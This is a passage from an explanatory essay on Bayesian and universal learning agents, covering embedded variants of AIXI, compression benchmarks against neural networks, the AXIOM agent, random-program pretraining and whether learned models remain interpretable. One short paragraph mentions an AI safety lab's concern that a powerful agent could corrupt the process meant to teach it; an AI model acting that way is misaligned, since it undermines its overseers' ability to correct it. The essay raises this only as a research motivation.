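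Most later work has been theoretical. Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues published in 2023, replaces the long search with a prediction of the agent's own future behaviour. It chooses the action that looks best now, assuming it will later act as it predicts. That would save a lot of planning, but the agent needs beliefs about itself.

### The agent inside its own world

Suppose a learner considers 1,000 hypotheses and runs each for up to a million steps before every decision. A decision can then take a billion steps. A complete hypothesis about the world has to predict the learner's next action, since that action affects what happens. To do so, the hypothesis would have to reproduce the billion steps, but the learner stops it after a million. Raising the limit to a billion doesn't help, because a decision can then take a trillion steps. Unless some shortcut gives the same answer,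 the true hypothesis always takes more steps than the learner allows.

AIXI has the same problem even without a time limit, because its hypotheses are programs and no program can compute what AIXI does. The original theory avoids this by treating actions as input from outside the world. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to someone playing a video game, who sees the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe that the game is simulating the player.

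The obvious way to include actions is to have a universal predictor model the whole history, including the actions. Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent joint AIXI and note that researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that it would fail. They tested it on a very simple environment where the reward equals the action, which is either 0 or 1. The ordinary AIXI mixture learns this with a limited total loss whatever the actions are. For joint AIXI, there is a sequence of actions on which the total log loss grows without limit, even though each reward repeats the digit just before it.

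The failure depends on an unnormalised predictor. With normalised probabilities, joint AIXI's predictor eventually learns any deterministic computable environment, whatever actions the agent takes. Whether this extends to environments with chance is an open problem. Wyeth and Hutter also point out that an imaginary opponent chooses the bad action sequence, and joint AIXI might never choose it. So we still don't know whether the agent would behave well in reasonable environments.

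Joint AIXI also treats its own actions as evidence. Suppose there are two equally likely worlds. In the first, the reward is always 1, and agents press a certain button 90 per cent of the time. In the second, the reward is always 0, and agents press the button 10 per cent of the time. Pressing has no effect in either world. Ordinary AIXI expects a reward of 0.5 whether or not it presses. For Joint AIXI, pressing suggests that it is in the first world, so it expects 0.9 if it presses and 0.1 if it doesn't, and it therefore presses.

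Wyeth and Hutter prefer MIRI's reflective AIXI, which gives the hypotheses access to a *reflective oracle*. This is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs which may themselves consult the device. It answers at random when a definite answer would contradict itself. The hypothesis class can then include worlds that contain the agent, so realizability becomes possible again. The oracle also has an anytime algorithm, which is a better result than anyone has shown for AIXI itself. But the agent still has unlimited time to think, so this approach doesn't help the learner with the million-step limit.

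### Agents that predict their own actions

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, developed this idea for worlds with several learning agents. Each of an agent's hypotheses is a whole "universe" that predicts both what the agent will see and what it will do. If an agent gives the true universe positive weight, its predictions converge to the truth even when the other agents keep learning. Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles to build a class of universes that meets this condition and includes every computable universe.

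An agent's beliefs about its own actions then become evidence about what others will do. Suppose two copies of an agent play a prisoner's dilemma in which each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting gives a higher payoff against any fixed choice by the other player. But an agent that thinks its copy is 90 per cent likely to make the same choice expects 2.7 from cooperating and 1.4 from defecting. With these payoffs, cooperating has the higher expected payoff whenever the chance of a matching choice is above 5/7.

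Meulemans and colleagues show that a simplicity prior favours such beliefs, because a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents. They also prove that their agents settle into a state in which each responds almost optimally to its own beliefs. Those beliefs only have to be accurate about what actually happens, so an agent that always defects may never discover that it is wrong to expect its copy to exploit cooperation, just as it may never learn what an untried lever does. The framework explains what an ideal agent should believe about itself, but it assumes unlimited computing power, as reflective AIXI does.

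### AIXI Labs

*AIXI Agent foundations*, a series of online posts, argues that researchers should state AIXI's supposed limitations rigorously, and that many of them can probably be repaired within the theory or won't arise in practice. AIXI Labs, an organisation for this line of work, launched on 22 July 2026, and Wyeth and Hutter both work there. It mainly aims to strengthen the technical case that superintelligent AI could cause a global catastrophe, and to develop prototypes of safeguards. It plans to analyse variants of AIXI, especially the cautious ones based on Michael Cohen's research, and transfer the most promising methods to agents that run on language models.

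Traps are central to AIXI Labs' case for studying AIXI. The lab argues that textbook reinforcement learning assumes there are no traps, and so can't address how to teach a powerful agent without letting the agent corrupt the teaching. The lab's open questions include how an embedded agent should reason about improving itself and how limits on computing change the preference for simple hypotheses.

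AIXI Labs doesn't plan to build a glass-box replacement for neural networks. It thinks building a safety theory directly on efficient algorithms is infeasible, because that would basically mean replacing deep learning. When a commenter suggested repeating the 2011 experiments with a language model that proposes actions and writes reward programs, the lab replied that it already had a name for roughly this idea, MC-AIXI-LLM. In another reply, it said it would not promote training that makes language models more like AIXI: "if anything we will be advocating against it".

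The most substantial objection in the comments is to AIXI Labs' belief that real systems become more like AIXI as they improve, which the lab admits it hasn't made rigorous. AIXI maximises reward, whereas engineers use reward as a signal meant to produce some desired behaviour, and they keep the training methods that transmit the signal well. The critic therefore sees little reason to believe that systems trained by popular methods converge to something like AIXI, and would rather study agents that have to work out what people want. The objection seems sound for present training methods, so the link between AIXI and real agents remains a conjecture that the lab will have to test by experiment.

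## Testing performance against neural networks

Regret theorems compare a learner with the hypotheses in its own class. That class usually doesn't include neural networks, so a learner with an excellent guarantee can still predict much worse than a network without one. Developers have to test both to find out which predicts better, and the result depends heavily on which conditions are the same for both.

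### What a fair test keeps equal

The Bayesian learner and the neural network should get the same data and use about the same amount of computing time. Prior knowledge is harder to account for. A builder who writes into the prior that objects keep moving in straight lines gives the Bayesian learner information that a network would have to learn from examples. A language model trained on much of the web has a similar advantage, because that training serves as a prior.

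Compression measures both advantages in bits. Arithmetic coding turns any predictor into a compressor, and the length of the compressed file is almost exactly the predictor's total log loss. Decompressing the file requires the same predictor, so a test can add the size of the program, including everything stored in it, to the size of the file. The *Large Text Compression Benchmark* ranks programs this way on a billion bytes of Wikipedia. *The 2026 Algorithmic Information Theory Data Compression Challenge* (2026) also requires the decompression program and limits memory to 8 gigabytes.

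Including the program's size in the compressed total matters a lot for large networks. Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, note that large pretrained models compress data very well, but do worse than standard compressors when the size of their parameters is included. A billion parameters of 16 bits each take up two gigabytes, twice the size of the uncompressed Wikipedia sample. Including the program's size makes sense for measuring how much a learner gets out of limited data, but is less relevant to someone who already has the network and wants to know which predictor works best.

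### Context trees against neural compressors

A standard test file contains *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and is about 152,000 bytes long. *Adaptive Context Tree Weighting* (2012) reports that context tree weighting shrank it by 69 per cent, to 2.46 bits per byte. The table compares this result with figures from *Nacrith* (2026), which presents a neural compressor of the same name, and from Wizwand's leaderboard *Lossless Compression on alice29.txt (test)* (2026). None of these figures includes the size of the program. The last column gives results for a 100-million-byte sample of Wikipedia.

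| Compressor | How it predicts | *Alice*, bits per byte | Wikipedia, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | Copies earlier strings | 2.85 | – |
| Context tree weighting | Exact Bayesian mixture | 2.46 | – |
| PAQ8px | Hundreds of models, combined by a neural network | 1.73 | 1.27 |
| CMIX | Over 2,000 models and a neural network | 1.63 | 1.17 |
| NNCP | Transformer that starts untrained | 3.96 | 1.19 |
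| ts_zip | Pretrained language model | 1.14 | – |
| Nacrith | Pretrained language model and simpler predictors | 0.92 | – |

NNCP is the fairest comparison for context tree weighting, because neither is pretrained. On *Alice*, NNCP's transformer compresses worse than gzip, since one short book isn't enough to train it. With several hundred times as much text, it nearly matches CMIX. At that size it probably compresses much better than context trees, because their hypothesis class stays narrow however much data they get.

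PAQ and CMIX do well on both files, but they are only partly glass boxes. Mahoney, who created PAQ, explains that many models predict the next bit independently and a neural network combines their predictions. Some of the models are specifically for text, executable programs or certain image formats, so people have put a lot of knowledge into them.

In the 2012 test, context tree weighting did worse than bzip2, a common compression program from the 1990s, on all eleven files, and worse than gzip on six. The largest gap was on a spreadsheet, where it needed 2.0 bits per byte and an early version of PAQ needed 0.09. Patterns in a spreadsheet often involve symbols a whole row apart, and a tree of recent symbols can't easily use them. Some improvement is possible within the Bayesian approach. In *Context Tree Switching*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2011) mix over a larger class of models with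 about the same amount of computation, and they report consistent gains on another standard set of files.

A later version of NNCP compressed the billion-byte sample to 107.3 million bytes and CMIX compressed it to 108.2 million, counting the unpacking program in both cases. NNCP took about three days and CMIX about seven. A transformer with no prior training can therefore beat CMIX's more than two thousand purpose-built models, but even with a billion bytes of text the margin is less than 1 per cent.

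The two pretrained compressors have by far the best scores on *Alice*, but the comparison favours them. The book is widely available on the web, so their networks may well have been trained on it. A network with 100 million 16-bit parameters would also take up 200 megabytes, over a thousand times the size of the book.

### Programs as explanations

The best-known early success of Bayesian learning from few examples is Bayesian program learning, which Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum published in 2015. Its hypotheses are small programs that draw a handwritten character stroke by stroke. Given a single image of an unfamiliar character, the algorithm searches for programs that could have drawn it, then estimates whether another image is likely to come from the same program.

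In the main test, people and machines were given one example of a new character and had to find a second example among 20 characters from the same alphabet. People were wrong 4.5 per cent of the time, Bayesian program learning 3.3 per cent and the best neural network 8 per cent. But Lake and colleagues had built into their program the knowledge that people draw characters with strokes, and had trained it on recordings of pen movements from 30 alphabets. In 2017 Pranav Shyam and colleagues reported a lower error rate, 1.5 per cent, on this kind of task for a neural network given only pixels.

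Tenenbaum's group later applied the idea to whole games. Da Costa (2024), in *Toward Universal and Interpretable World Models for Open-ended Learning Agents*, describes agents that hold Bayesian beliefs about which program runs the game and choose actions partly to find out more. On a set of simplified Atari games, the agents learned about as efficiently as people and progressed in a similar way.

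Da Costa also points out why this approach is hard to extend. The agents search through programs, up to a certain length, written in the same language as the games, so realizability holds by construction. Even then, the list of possible programs is enormous. In a more complex world it may be too long to search, and nobody knows which language would describe the real world.

More recently, researchers have tried to make the search manageable. In 2023 Ria Das, Tenenbaum, Armando Solar-Lezama and Zenna Tavares published a method that uses observations of a small grid world to write a program that reproduces it, including variables that never appear on the screen. PoE-World, which Kevin Ellis's group published in 2025, combines many short programs that each predict a small part of a game. People can read these programs, but a language model proposes them, so much of the search still happens inside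 a black box.

Tenenbaum, Ellis, Tavares and others also released a benchmark of 43 grid worlds in 2025. It tests whether a person or AI model that has explored a world can predict hidden parts of it, plan in it and notice when its rules change. People did better than the three leading AI models the team tested, which newer models have since replaced. The result suggests that those models lacked something needed for learning new worlds, but it doesn't show that program inference would provide it.

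### AXIOM

Heins, Van de Maele and colleagues (2025), in *AXIOM*, present an agent that learns arcade games from pixels without a neural network. The team works at VERSES, a company with a commercial interest in the approach. AXIOM's hypotheses describe objects instead of programs, and four Bayesian mixture models do the work:

1. One model divides the pixels of each frame among objects, each with a position, colour and shape.
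2. Another sorts the objects into types, so that the agent can apply what it learns about one ball to every similar ball.
3. A shared library of simple motions, such as falling or bouncing, predicts where each object goes next.
4. The last model looks at an object, its nearest neighbour, the agent's action and the reward, and predicts which motion will follow.

When nothing in a model explains a new observation well enough, the model adds a component. Every 500 frames, AXIOM tries merging components of the last model and keeps a merger if the simpler version better predicts rewards and motions. Merging turns many single events into a general rule, for example that the player loses points whenever the ball hits the bottom of the screen. The updates are variational approximations that treat the objects as independent, so the exact mixture bound doesn't apply.

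To choose an action, AXIOM simulates possible futures and scores each by adding the expected reward to the expected information about how objects interact. The team compared it with BBF and DreamerV3, two neural-network agents known for learning from little data. Each agent played ten games ten times each, with 10,000 steps per run, or about 12 minutes of human play. The table gives average total rewards.

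| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 | AXIOM without the information term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −90 | −114 | −71 |
| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 | 8 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 | −7 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 | −32 |
| Explode | 180 | 101 | 35 | 190 |
| Fruits | 182 | 86 | 60 | 200 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 | 207 |
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 | 216 |
| Impact | 189 | 122 | 168 | 181 |
| Jump | −55 | −96 | −55 | −43 |

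AXIOM beat both rivals in six games, four of them by a large margin. It tied with one of them in two games and did worse than both in Cross and Drive. Heins and colleagues claim that it did at least as well as its rivals in every game, which is inconsistent with their own numbers. Removing the information term raised AXIOM's average in eight of the ten games, although most of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. Exploring to gain information can apparently lower the overall score in runs this short.

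AXIOM has at most 1.6 million parameters, compared with 6.5 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3. On the same graphics processor, it updates its model in 18 milliseconds per step, while BBF takes 135. But AXIOM also spends 252 to 534 milliseconds per step planning, which BBF doesn't do. AXIOM therefore needs more computing time than BBF, though it learns from less experience. Running 10,000 steps takes AXIOM 45 to 92 minutes, BBF about 23 minutes and DreamerV3 nearly three hours.

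The more serious problem is that the VERSES team designed both the agent and the games, and the games closely match the assumptions, or prior, built into the agent. According to *AXIOM*, the company's own paper, every object in the games is a single-coloured shape that moves in straight segments. At most one interaction happens per frame, and any reward arrives in the same step as the event that caused it. VERSES acknowledges that AXIOM's success comes from this match, and leaves more complex visual scenes, as in Atari games, and worlds like Minecraft to future work.

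The experiment is good evidence that a Bayesian agent with the right assumptions can learn quickly from pixels. It provides much less evidence about what happens when those assumptions are only partly right. An independent team could test this with the published code and games, preferably on games that people outside the company have written.

### Networks trained on random programs

The results so far compare Bayesian learners with neural networks, but a network can also learn to imitate a Bayesian mixture without anyone programming Bayes' rule into it. Suppose someone repeatedly picks one of the earlier learner's three possible coins according to its prior weight, tosses it many times and trains a network to predict the next toss. Among the sequences that start with three heads, 65 per cent continue with another. After three heads, the network therefore minimises its average log loss by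 giving heads a probability of 65 per cent, as the mixture does.

Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues applied this to Solomonoff's theory in *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024). They trained networks on the output of randomly chosen programs, which in practice need a time limit. They suggest that such data can teach a network strategies for universal prediction.

In *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, Bloem (2025) tested whether such training also helps with real data. He fed random characters through neural networks with random weights, fed some of the outputs through more random networks, and trained transformers to predict the resulting sequences. The transformers, which had never seen any text, then had to predict Wikipedia articles, a German book and computer code.

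Bloem compared the transformers with a Markov model, which predicts each character from at most the five before it. The Markov model learned from the same text that the transformer received as context. On the real data, the transformers did substantially better, and larger transformers did better than smaller ones. This is remarkable, especially since Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues found that small transformers trained on real data generally transfer poorly to kinds of data they haven't seen.

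On most of Bloem's artificial data sets, however, the transformers did no better than the Markov model. One data set consists of blocks of six random bits followed by the same six bits in reverse. A predictor that knew this rule would lose half a bit per character on average. A short program can express the rule, and an exact universal mixture would soon find it, but the transformers didn't.

Bloem also trained one of his transformers further on real text. It reached a given level of performance after about a million fewer sequences than one that started from scratch. That doesn't count the roughly 20 million artificial sequences it had already seen, so pretraining reduces the total amount of training only if people reuse the same network for many tasks.

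In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) found that the choice of programs matters a great deal. In one version, they picked programs at random with a Solomonoff-style preference for short ones. In another, a second transformer wrote the programs and was rewarded when their output would push the first transformer further in the direction it had recently been learning. Both versions used the same programming language, but the first transformer's predictions of real data improved much faster in the second version as computation increased.

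Random sampling rarely produces anything interesting. Cowsik and colleagues drew 164 million programs from the fixed prior, and the only recognisable mathematical sequences they found were arithmetic ones, such as 1, 3, 5, 7. The program-writing transformer produced a Fibonacci sequence by round 512, but they estimate that sampling from the prior would take more than 53,000 rounds. A network must be trained on enough useful programs to learn from them, whereas a Bayesian mixture only has to give a useful program some weight.

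Networks trained on the output of hand-designed grammars, which contain more human knowledge and produce nested structures like those in language, still predicted text and code better than the self-taught network. The self-taught network did better on images, music and speech. Cowsik and colleagues don't expect such training to replace real data, because a network can't learn the facts about a particular world from computation alone.

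### Why the imitation is still a black box

*Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) argues that training a language model is equivalent to a computable approximation of the Solomonoff prior. The paper counts certain programs constructed from a language model and shows that their total weight is at most the Solomonoff prior's. That inequality alone is very weak evidence that language models are already Bayesian learners, since it would hold for any selection of programs, including a useless one.

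*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) makes the opposite case. Any good general predictor exploits visible regularities, so many learners besides a Solomonoff-style one would also compress well. Showing that a network approximates Solomonoff's predictor would require evidence that it weights explanations by program length. This seems right, and Bloem's reversed bits show how far a trained network can fall short of the ideal.

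With Bloem's method, people know exactly where the training data came from, and theory defines what an ideal learner would predict from them. But this doesn't explain what the trained network computes. The mixture bound also doesn't automatically apply to the network, because training only pushes its predictions towards the mixture's on the training sequences and doesn't guarantee that they agree on new ones. In the self-play version, a trained network also generates the data, so nobody has written down the prior.

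One can still study the network from outside, as Cowsik and colleagues did by giving theirs examples of addition and watching its predictions change. At first it predicted common values, then it repeated earlier ones, and after several mistakes its predictions became much less certain. After about four examples it got the last four binary digits of the sums right, and after eight it got the first four right as well. This describes the network's behavior well but doesn't explain the mechanism behind it. Builders could also check the network against an exact mixture on a small class, as they can with a sampler, but agreement wouldn't prove anything about larger classes.

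### The gap on open-ended text

Context tree weighting can process any text, and *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026) uses it on raw text as part of a method for evaluating other models' writing. The tree's context is the previous 20 bits, or two and a half ordinary letters, which is too short to hold even a three-letter word.

Its score on *Alice* means that it gives the correct next character a probability of about 18 per cent, on a geometric average, compared with 53 per cent for Nacrith. This understates the gap, because modern language models are far larger than the ones people use for compression, and they answer questions, write software and follow instructions. None of the glass-box learners in these comparisons can do any of that, so they are far from replacing current language models.

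### Why the gap exists

Context trees have a shortcut for computing their mixture, and AXIOM's components are simple enough that known formulas give its approximate updates. But the model classes with such shortcuts are narrow. A broad class, such as all programs, has to be searched, and neural networks have a much better way of searching.

Suppose a learner has to decide whether a machine adds its two inputs or multiplies them. Given 2 and 3, the machine outputs 5. A program has to contain one operation or the other, and a wrong choice gives no hint about how to fix it. A smooth version blends the two:

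output = p × (2 + 3) + (1 − p) × (2 × 3) = 6 − p

The squared error is (1 − p)². At p = 0.5 it is 0.25, and its slope shows that raising p will reduce it. A few small steps in that direction bring p close to 1, which means addition. A neural network is smooth in this way throughout, so a single calculation shows how to change every parameter to reduce the error, even if there are billions of them. This takes only a few times as much computation as a prediction.

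Replacing a discrete choice with a smooth one, called a continuous relaxation, is hard to do for whole programs. At p = 0.5 the blend outputs 5.5, which neither operation would give. With thousands of such choices, some of them about when to stop a loop, the search can settle on a blend that doesn't correspond to any working program. It is also unclear what a smooth version of logical induction, with its growing list of traders, would look like. Training a transformer, by contrast, can be seen as a smooth version of the prediction problem that Solomonoff's theory solves in the ideal case. Following the slope works very well for large networks in practice, though nobody has fully explained why.

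Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, offers another explanation in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", which looks back on chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers in these fields kept building their own understanding of the problem into their systems, which helped at first. In the long run, general methods that could use more computation did better, because computation kept getting cheaper.

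This is a warning for AXIOM and for PAQ's specialised models, which depend on people's ideas about their subject. It is less clearly an objection to a universal prior, which contains very little human knowledge. The problem with a universal prior is that nobody has found a way to turn more computation into proportionally better predictions, as training does for neural networks. Cowsik and colleagues' experiment fits this explanation, since the same programs became more useful once a network learned which ones to run. Some evidence does go against Sutton's view, since hand-designed grammars still won on text and code, and CMIX is less than 1 per cent behind the best transformer on a billion bytes of Wikipedia.

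### Is data efficiency the fairer measure?

Defenders of Bayesian methods can reply that these comparisons favor whichever method has the most data. Language models are trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, while people learn a new game in minutes. If the aim is to find the better learning principle, it makes sense to give both methods the same small amount of data. Under those conditions, context trees beat an untrained transformer on a short book, and AXIOM learns several games much faster than the neural networks it was tested against. Data efficiency also matters when observations are expensive, dangerous or rare.

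The reply is reasonable, but like any other comparison, it has to account for each system's priors. AXIOM needs little data partly because its designers built in assumptions about the games. If that is allowed, it is hard to object to a pretrained network, which also starts with knowledge and then learns new patterns from a few examples. However, people wrote AXIOM's assumptions down, whereas the network's are spread across its parameters.

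Neural networks don't always need much data either. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025) uses a small network to approximate the best possible compression of each visual puzzle, without training on any others. It solves about a fifth of the evaluation puzzles. Leading pretrained models now solve nearly all puzzles of this kind, but the small network's results show that a Bayesian-style preference for short descriptions can also guide gradient descent.

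A better test of the principle would give a Bayesian learner and a network the same small data set, the same computing budget and equally detailed prior knowledge, on tasks that neither system's developers designed. It would then increase the data and computation in steps and report performance at each one. If the Bayesian learner were ahead only at the start, its advantage would probably come from its prior. If it stayed ahead, the case for building learning algorithms from Bayesian principles would be much stronger.

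## Whether the learned model stays readable

Three labelled weights are easy to read, but a learner that rivalled neural networks would hold vastly more. In *Glass box learners want to be black box*, Wyeth argues that people would probably be unable to read it. He thinks someone could write a fairly short algorithm for intelligence, but that the algorithm would learn and modify itself until it looked like noise. He labels the essay intuitive speculation with scattered mathematical justification, and gives four reasons:

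- Neural networks start from fairly simple code and become very complicated as they learn.
- Shane Legg proved that a predictor which can learn every sequence up to some complexity must be about that complex itself.
- An object that someone has compressed as far as possible looks like noise.
- By Blum's speedup theorem, some problems have no best algorithm, only an endless series of better ones.

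The first reason is based on systems whose designers didn't choose a readable format for what they learn, so it is only weak evidence about learners whose designers did.

### Legg's theorem

Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, asked whether a computable method could be as elegant as Solomonoff's and nearly as powerful. His predictors are programs that read the digits so far and guess the next one, with no limit on computing time. A predictor learns a sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes. Complexity is again the length in bits of the shortest program.

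The proof uses the opponent from Putnam's argument, but also counts the length of the opponent's program:

1. Take any computable predictor p.
2. Write a program that runs p before any digits have appeared and prints the opposite of its guess. The program then runs p on the digits printed so far, prints the opposite again, and continues forever.
3. The predictor gets every digit wrong, so it never learns this sequence.
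4. The program consists of p and some fixed instructions, which take c bits. The complexity of the sequence is therefore at most p's complexity plus c.
5. Suppose p learns every sequence with a complexity of up to n bits. It doesn't learn this one, so this one's complexity must be above n. Therefore p's own complexity must be above n − c.

If c is 200, a predictor that learns every sequence of up to 10,000 bits must itself have more than 9,800 bits. Guessing at random doesn't help, just as it doesn't in Putnam's argument.

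For example, suppose a predictor guesses whichever digit has most often followed the current last digit. If there is a tie or no data, it guesses 0.

| Digits so far | What has followed the last digit | Guess | Opponent prints |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | Nothing yet | 0 | 1 |
| 11 | One 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 110 | Nothing yet | 0 | 1 |
| 1101 | One 1, one 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 11011 | Two 1s, one 0 | 1 | 0 |
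| 110110 | One 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1101100 | One 1, one 0 | 0 | 1 |

After the first three digits, the sequence repeats 1100 forever. A predictor that looked at the last two digits would soon learn it, but the same procedure would then print a different sequence to defeat that predictor.

Legg also shows that the bound is nearly exact. For n = 1,000, a predictor of about 1,021 bits plus a constant is enough. It stores the number of programs of up to 1,000 bits that keep printing forever. Before each guess, it runs all programs up to that length until that many have printed enough digits, then predicts the next digit from one that matches the data so far. No general method can compute the stored number, so we know that the predictor exists but cannot write it down.

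### Which sequences need a complex predictor

Legg's theorem is about learning every sequence up to some complexity, including many that nobody will ever encounter. But a simple predictor can learn a complex sequence. For example, a predictor that always guesses 0 learns any sequence that is all zeros from some point on, even if a billion random digits come first. Legg also describes a short predictor that learns every sequence whose first n digits some program can print within 2ⁿ steps, for all large enough n. After seeing n digits, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps, finds the first one in a fixed ordering whose output matches those digits, and predicts the digit that program prints next. So the only sequences that require a complex predictor are ones that take impractically long to compute.

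The theorem is still relevant to the real world despite this, because the short predictor is too slow to use. After only 50 digits, it may need 5 × 10³⁰ steps to make its next guess. Legg notes that his proof also works for measures of complexity that include computing time, because reversing a guess takes almost no time. A program that outputs the opposite of each guess is therefore nearly as fast as the predictor itself.

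In practice, a very general predictor has to be long or slow. If we measure complexity as the program's length in bits plus the base-two logarithm of the steps it takes per guess, a predictor that needs a complexity of 100 could have a 60-bit program and take 2⁴⁰ steps per guess. Wyeth accepts this in *Paradigms for computation*, where he supposes that enough computation could make a simple algorithm perform well.

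He also accepts that a simple program can get around the theorem by treating the first part of its input as the code of a complicated learner, then running that learner on the rest. An opponent who hasn't seen the first part can't work out what the learner will guess. Language models do something similar, since they take in an enormous amount of text before anyone uses them.

This concession helps Wyeth's case. Legg's theorem is about a program before it has seen any data, so it doesn't directly limit what a learned model looks like. But if a powerful predictor needs many bits and its source code contains few, the rest must come from the data and end up in the learned model. This is a good argument that a capable learner's model will be large.

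How large the learned model must be depends on the world. A commenter under *Paradigms for computation* suggested that if the laws of physics are simple, the world's complexity may be low enough for glass-box learners. Wyeth replied that a learner inside the universe has limited sensors, so it also needs information to locate its own observations. For example, a few lines of code can print every 100-digit binary string, but specifying one of them takes 100 digits. The commenter hoped that Kosoy's infra-Bayesian physicalism would avoid this, because it doesn't give the learner's own viewpoint a special status. Wyeth answered that the difficulty is part of the problem itself, so no theory can remove it. He seems to be right, since a learner that knew all of physics would still have to learn a city's streets one by one.

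A large model can still be readable. An encyclopedia contains far more than anyone can keep in mind, but a reader can find and understand the article on tires without reading the rest. Legg's theorem gives a minimum size for a predictor but doesn't restrict how its contents are organised.

### A limit on proofs

Legg's second result is that every consistent formal system, such as the standard axioms of mathematics, has a limit m. For any n above m, some predictors learn every sequence of complexity up to n, but no proof in the system can show that any particular predictor does.

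To see why, imagine a program that goes through all possible proofs in order. When it finds a proof that some predictor learns every sequence up to n, it prints that predictor and stops. The program needs to contain only the axioms, some instructions and the number n. Suppose this takes 1,000 bits, and n is 5,000. If the search succeeded, 1,000 bits would be enough to produce the predictor, but by the first theorem such a predictor needs nearly 5,000. So there is no such proof. Legg estimates that m is around 1,000 for reasonable choices of axioms and machine.

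Legg concludes that work on very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. This isn't a serious problem for builders, because they don't need the guarantee that people can't prove, which would also cover sequences nobody could ever compute. The mixture bound has a two-line proof however many hypotheses there are, and Legg proves that his short predictor learns every sequence that some program can print fast enough.

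### Does compressed knowledge look like noise?

There are 2ⁿ binary strings of length n but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻⁹ programs of at most n − 10 bits, so fewer than one string in 500 has a description ten or more bits shorter than itself. The shortest program for anything can't itself be shortened much, because the result would be a shorter program for the same thing. It therefore has no pattern that a compressor could use. In *Glass box learners want to be black box*, Wyeth pictures deep knowledge as white noise that is packed into a brain and that the right machine can execute.

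The mathematics is correct, but it has little to do with readability. A well-compressed encyclopedia also looks like noise, but anyone with the right program can unpack it in seconds. A commenter under Wyeth's essay describes an approximation to Solomonoff's predictor that stores the first digits of the probability that a random program halts. Each extra digit roughly halves the prior weight of the programs that the predictor stops too early. These digits look perfectly random, yet one sentence explains what they mean. Conversely, people can often compress a neural network's parameters a lot, so the parameters aren't noise, but people still can't read them.

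A learner also doesn't have to store its knowledge as compactly as possible. Context tree weighting can keep millions of separate counts, many of them redundant, and still compute its mixture exactly.

### Blum's speedup theorem

Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that some computable functions have no fastest program, even approximately. For any program that computes such a function, another computes it much faster on all but finitely many inputs. Wyeth takes this as a sign that there may be no best learner either, and that learners could become more and more complicated as they improve.

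A commenter on his essay sketches the proof. The task is to simulate the first N programs on a list, with vastly more steps for the early ones. A faster method stores the results for the first few programs. If one of these programs never halts, the slow method has to run it for all the steps allowed, while the fast method skips it because it has stored the fact that the program never halts. Each further speedup requires more such facts, and no general procedure can produce them all. The commenter concludes that the series has a fastest method if we accept only methods that standard mathematics can prove correct.

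So better performance can require more stored facts. But the theorem is about functions constructed for the purpose, and it doesn't show that predicting text or camera images has the same requirement. The lack of a best learner also needn't be a problem, since builders only need a good one. And the stored facts are readable. Anyone can understand a note that program 17 never halts, even if they can't check whether it is true.

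### Fixing the format

Builders can reply to Wyeth that the learning algorithm determines the form of what it learns, even if not its content. A learner might have a billion concepts, but its designers would know what types of concept it has, which parts of the system use each type and how new data change the concepts. AXIOM, for example, always describes a game in terms of objects, types of object and motions. Every node in a context tree stores the same kinds of numbers, however large the tree becomes.

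Restricting the format can also help with black-box training. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* describes networks whose weights are mostly zero. At a fixed size, setting more weights to zero made the networks easier to interpret but less capable. Larger networks had a better trade-off. One test task was to close quoted text in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The most interpretable networks contained a separate circuit that stored the opening mark and repeated it. These results are evidence against the idea that greater capability always makes a model harder to read, though choosing a quotation mark is a very small task.

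Someone can know the format of a learned model without understanding its content. For example, a child can follow the rule "halve the number if it is even; otherwise triple it and add one", but nobody has proved that repeatedly applying it to any positive whole number eventually leads to 1. A learned model made of short, clear rules could behave in ways that are just as hard to foresee.

Da Costa proposes sparse Bayesian networks as a format for world models. A Bayesian network is a diagram whose arrows show which variables directly influence others, and a sparse one has few arrows. With 20 yes-or-no variables, a table of every combination needs over a million probabilities. If each variable depends directly on at most two others, the network needs at most 80. Da Costa says that such networks can approximate a broad range of random processes, but says only that models learned this way may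 be interpretable and practical at scale.

Even a small Bayesian network can be hard to explain. Suppose a burglary or an earthquake can set off an alarm. Once the alarm has gone off, news of an earthquake makes a burglary less likely, although no arrow connects the two. In a larger network, many such influences combine. *Trying to approximate statistical models with scoring tables* describes six months of work on how to break a network's reasoning into a series of arguments and decide how much each one matters. The length of that effort suggests that labelled variables and arrows aren't enough to make a network's reasoning easy to follow.

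### Standalone world-models

In *Research Agenda* (2025), Thane Ruthenis proposes to build a powerful world-model that isn't part of an agent. He wants reading it to be about as hard as reading a vast codebase combined with a new physics textbook, which would be difficult but much easier than making the scientific discoveries oneself. He also wants the model to have a hierarchy that lets people quickly find specific information.

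The method searches for the shortest description of a large and varied collection of data, measuring length in a language people can read, such as Python. Ruthenis expects the result to be readable because he thinks the world has layers. People understand a body in terms of organs and organs in terms of cells, and each step is simple enough for people's small working memory. A description without repetition should have the same layers, since it would store only once what many cells have in common.

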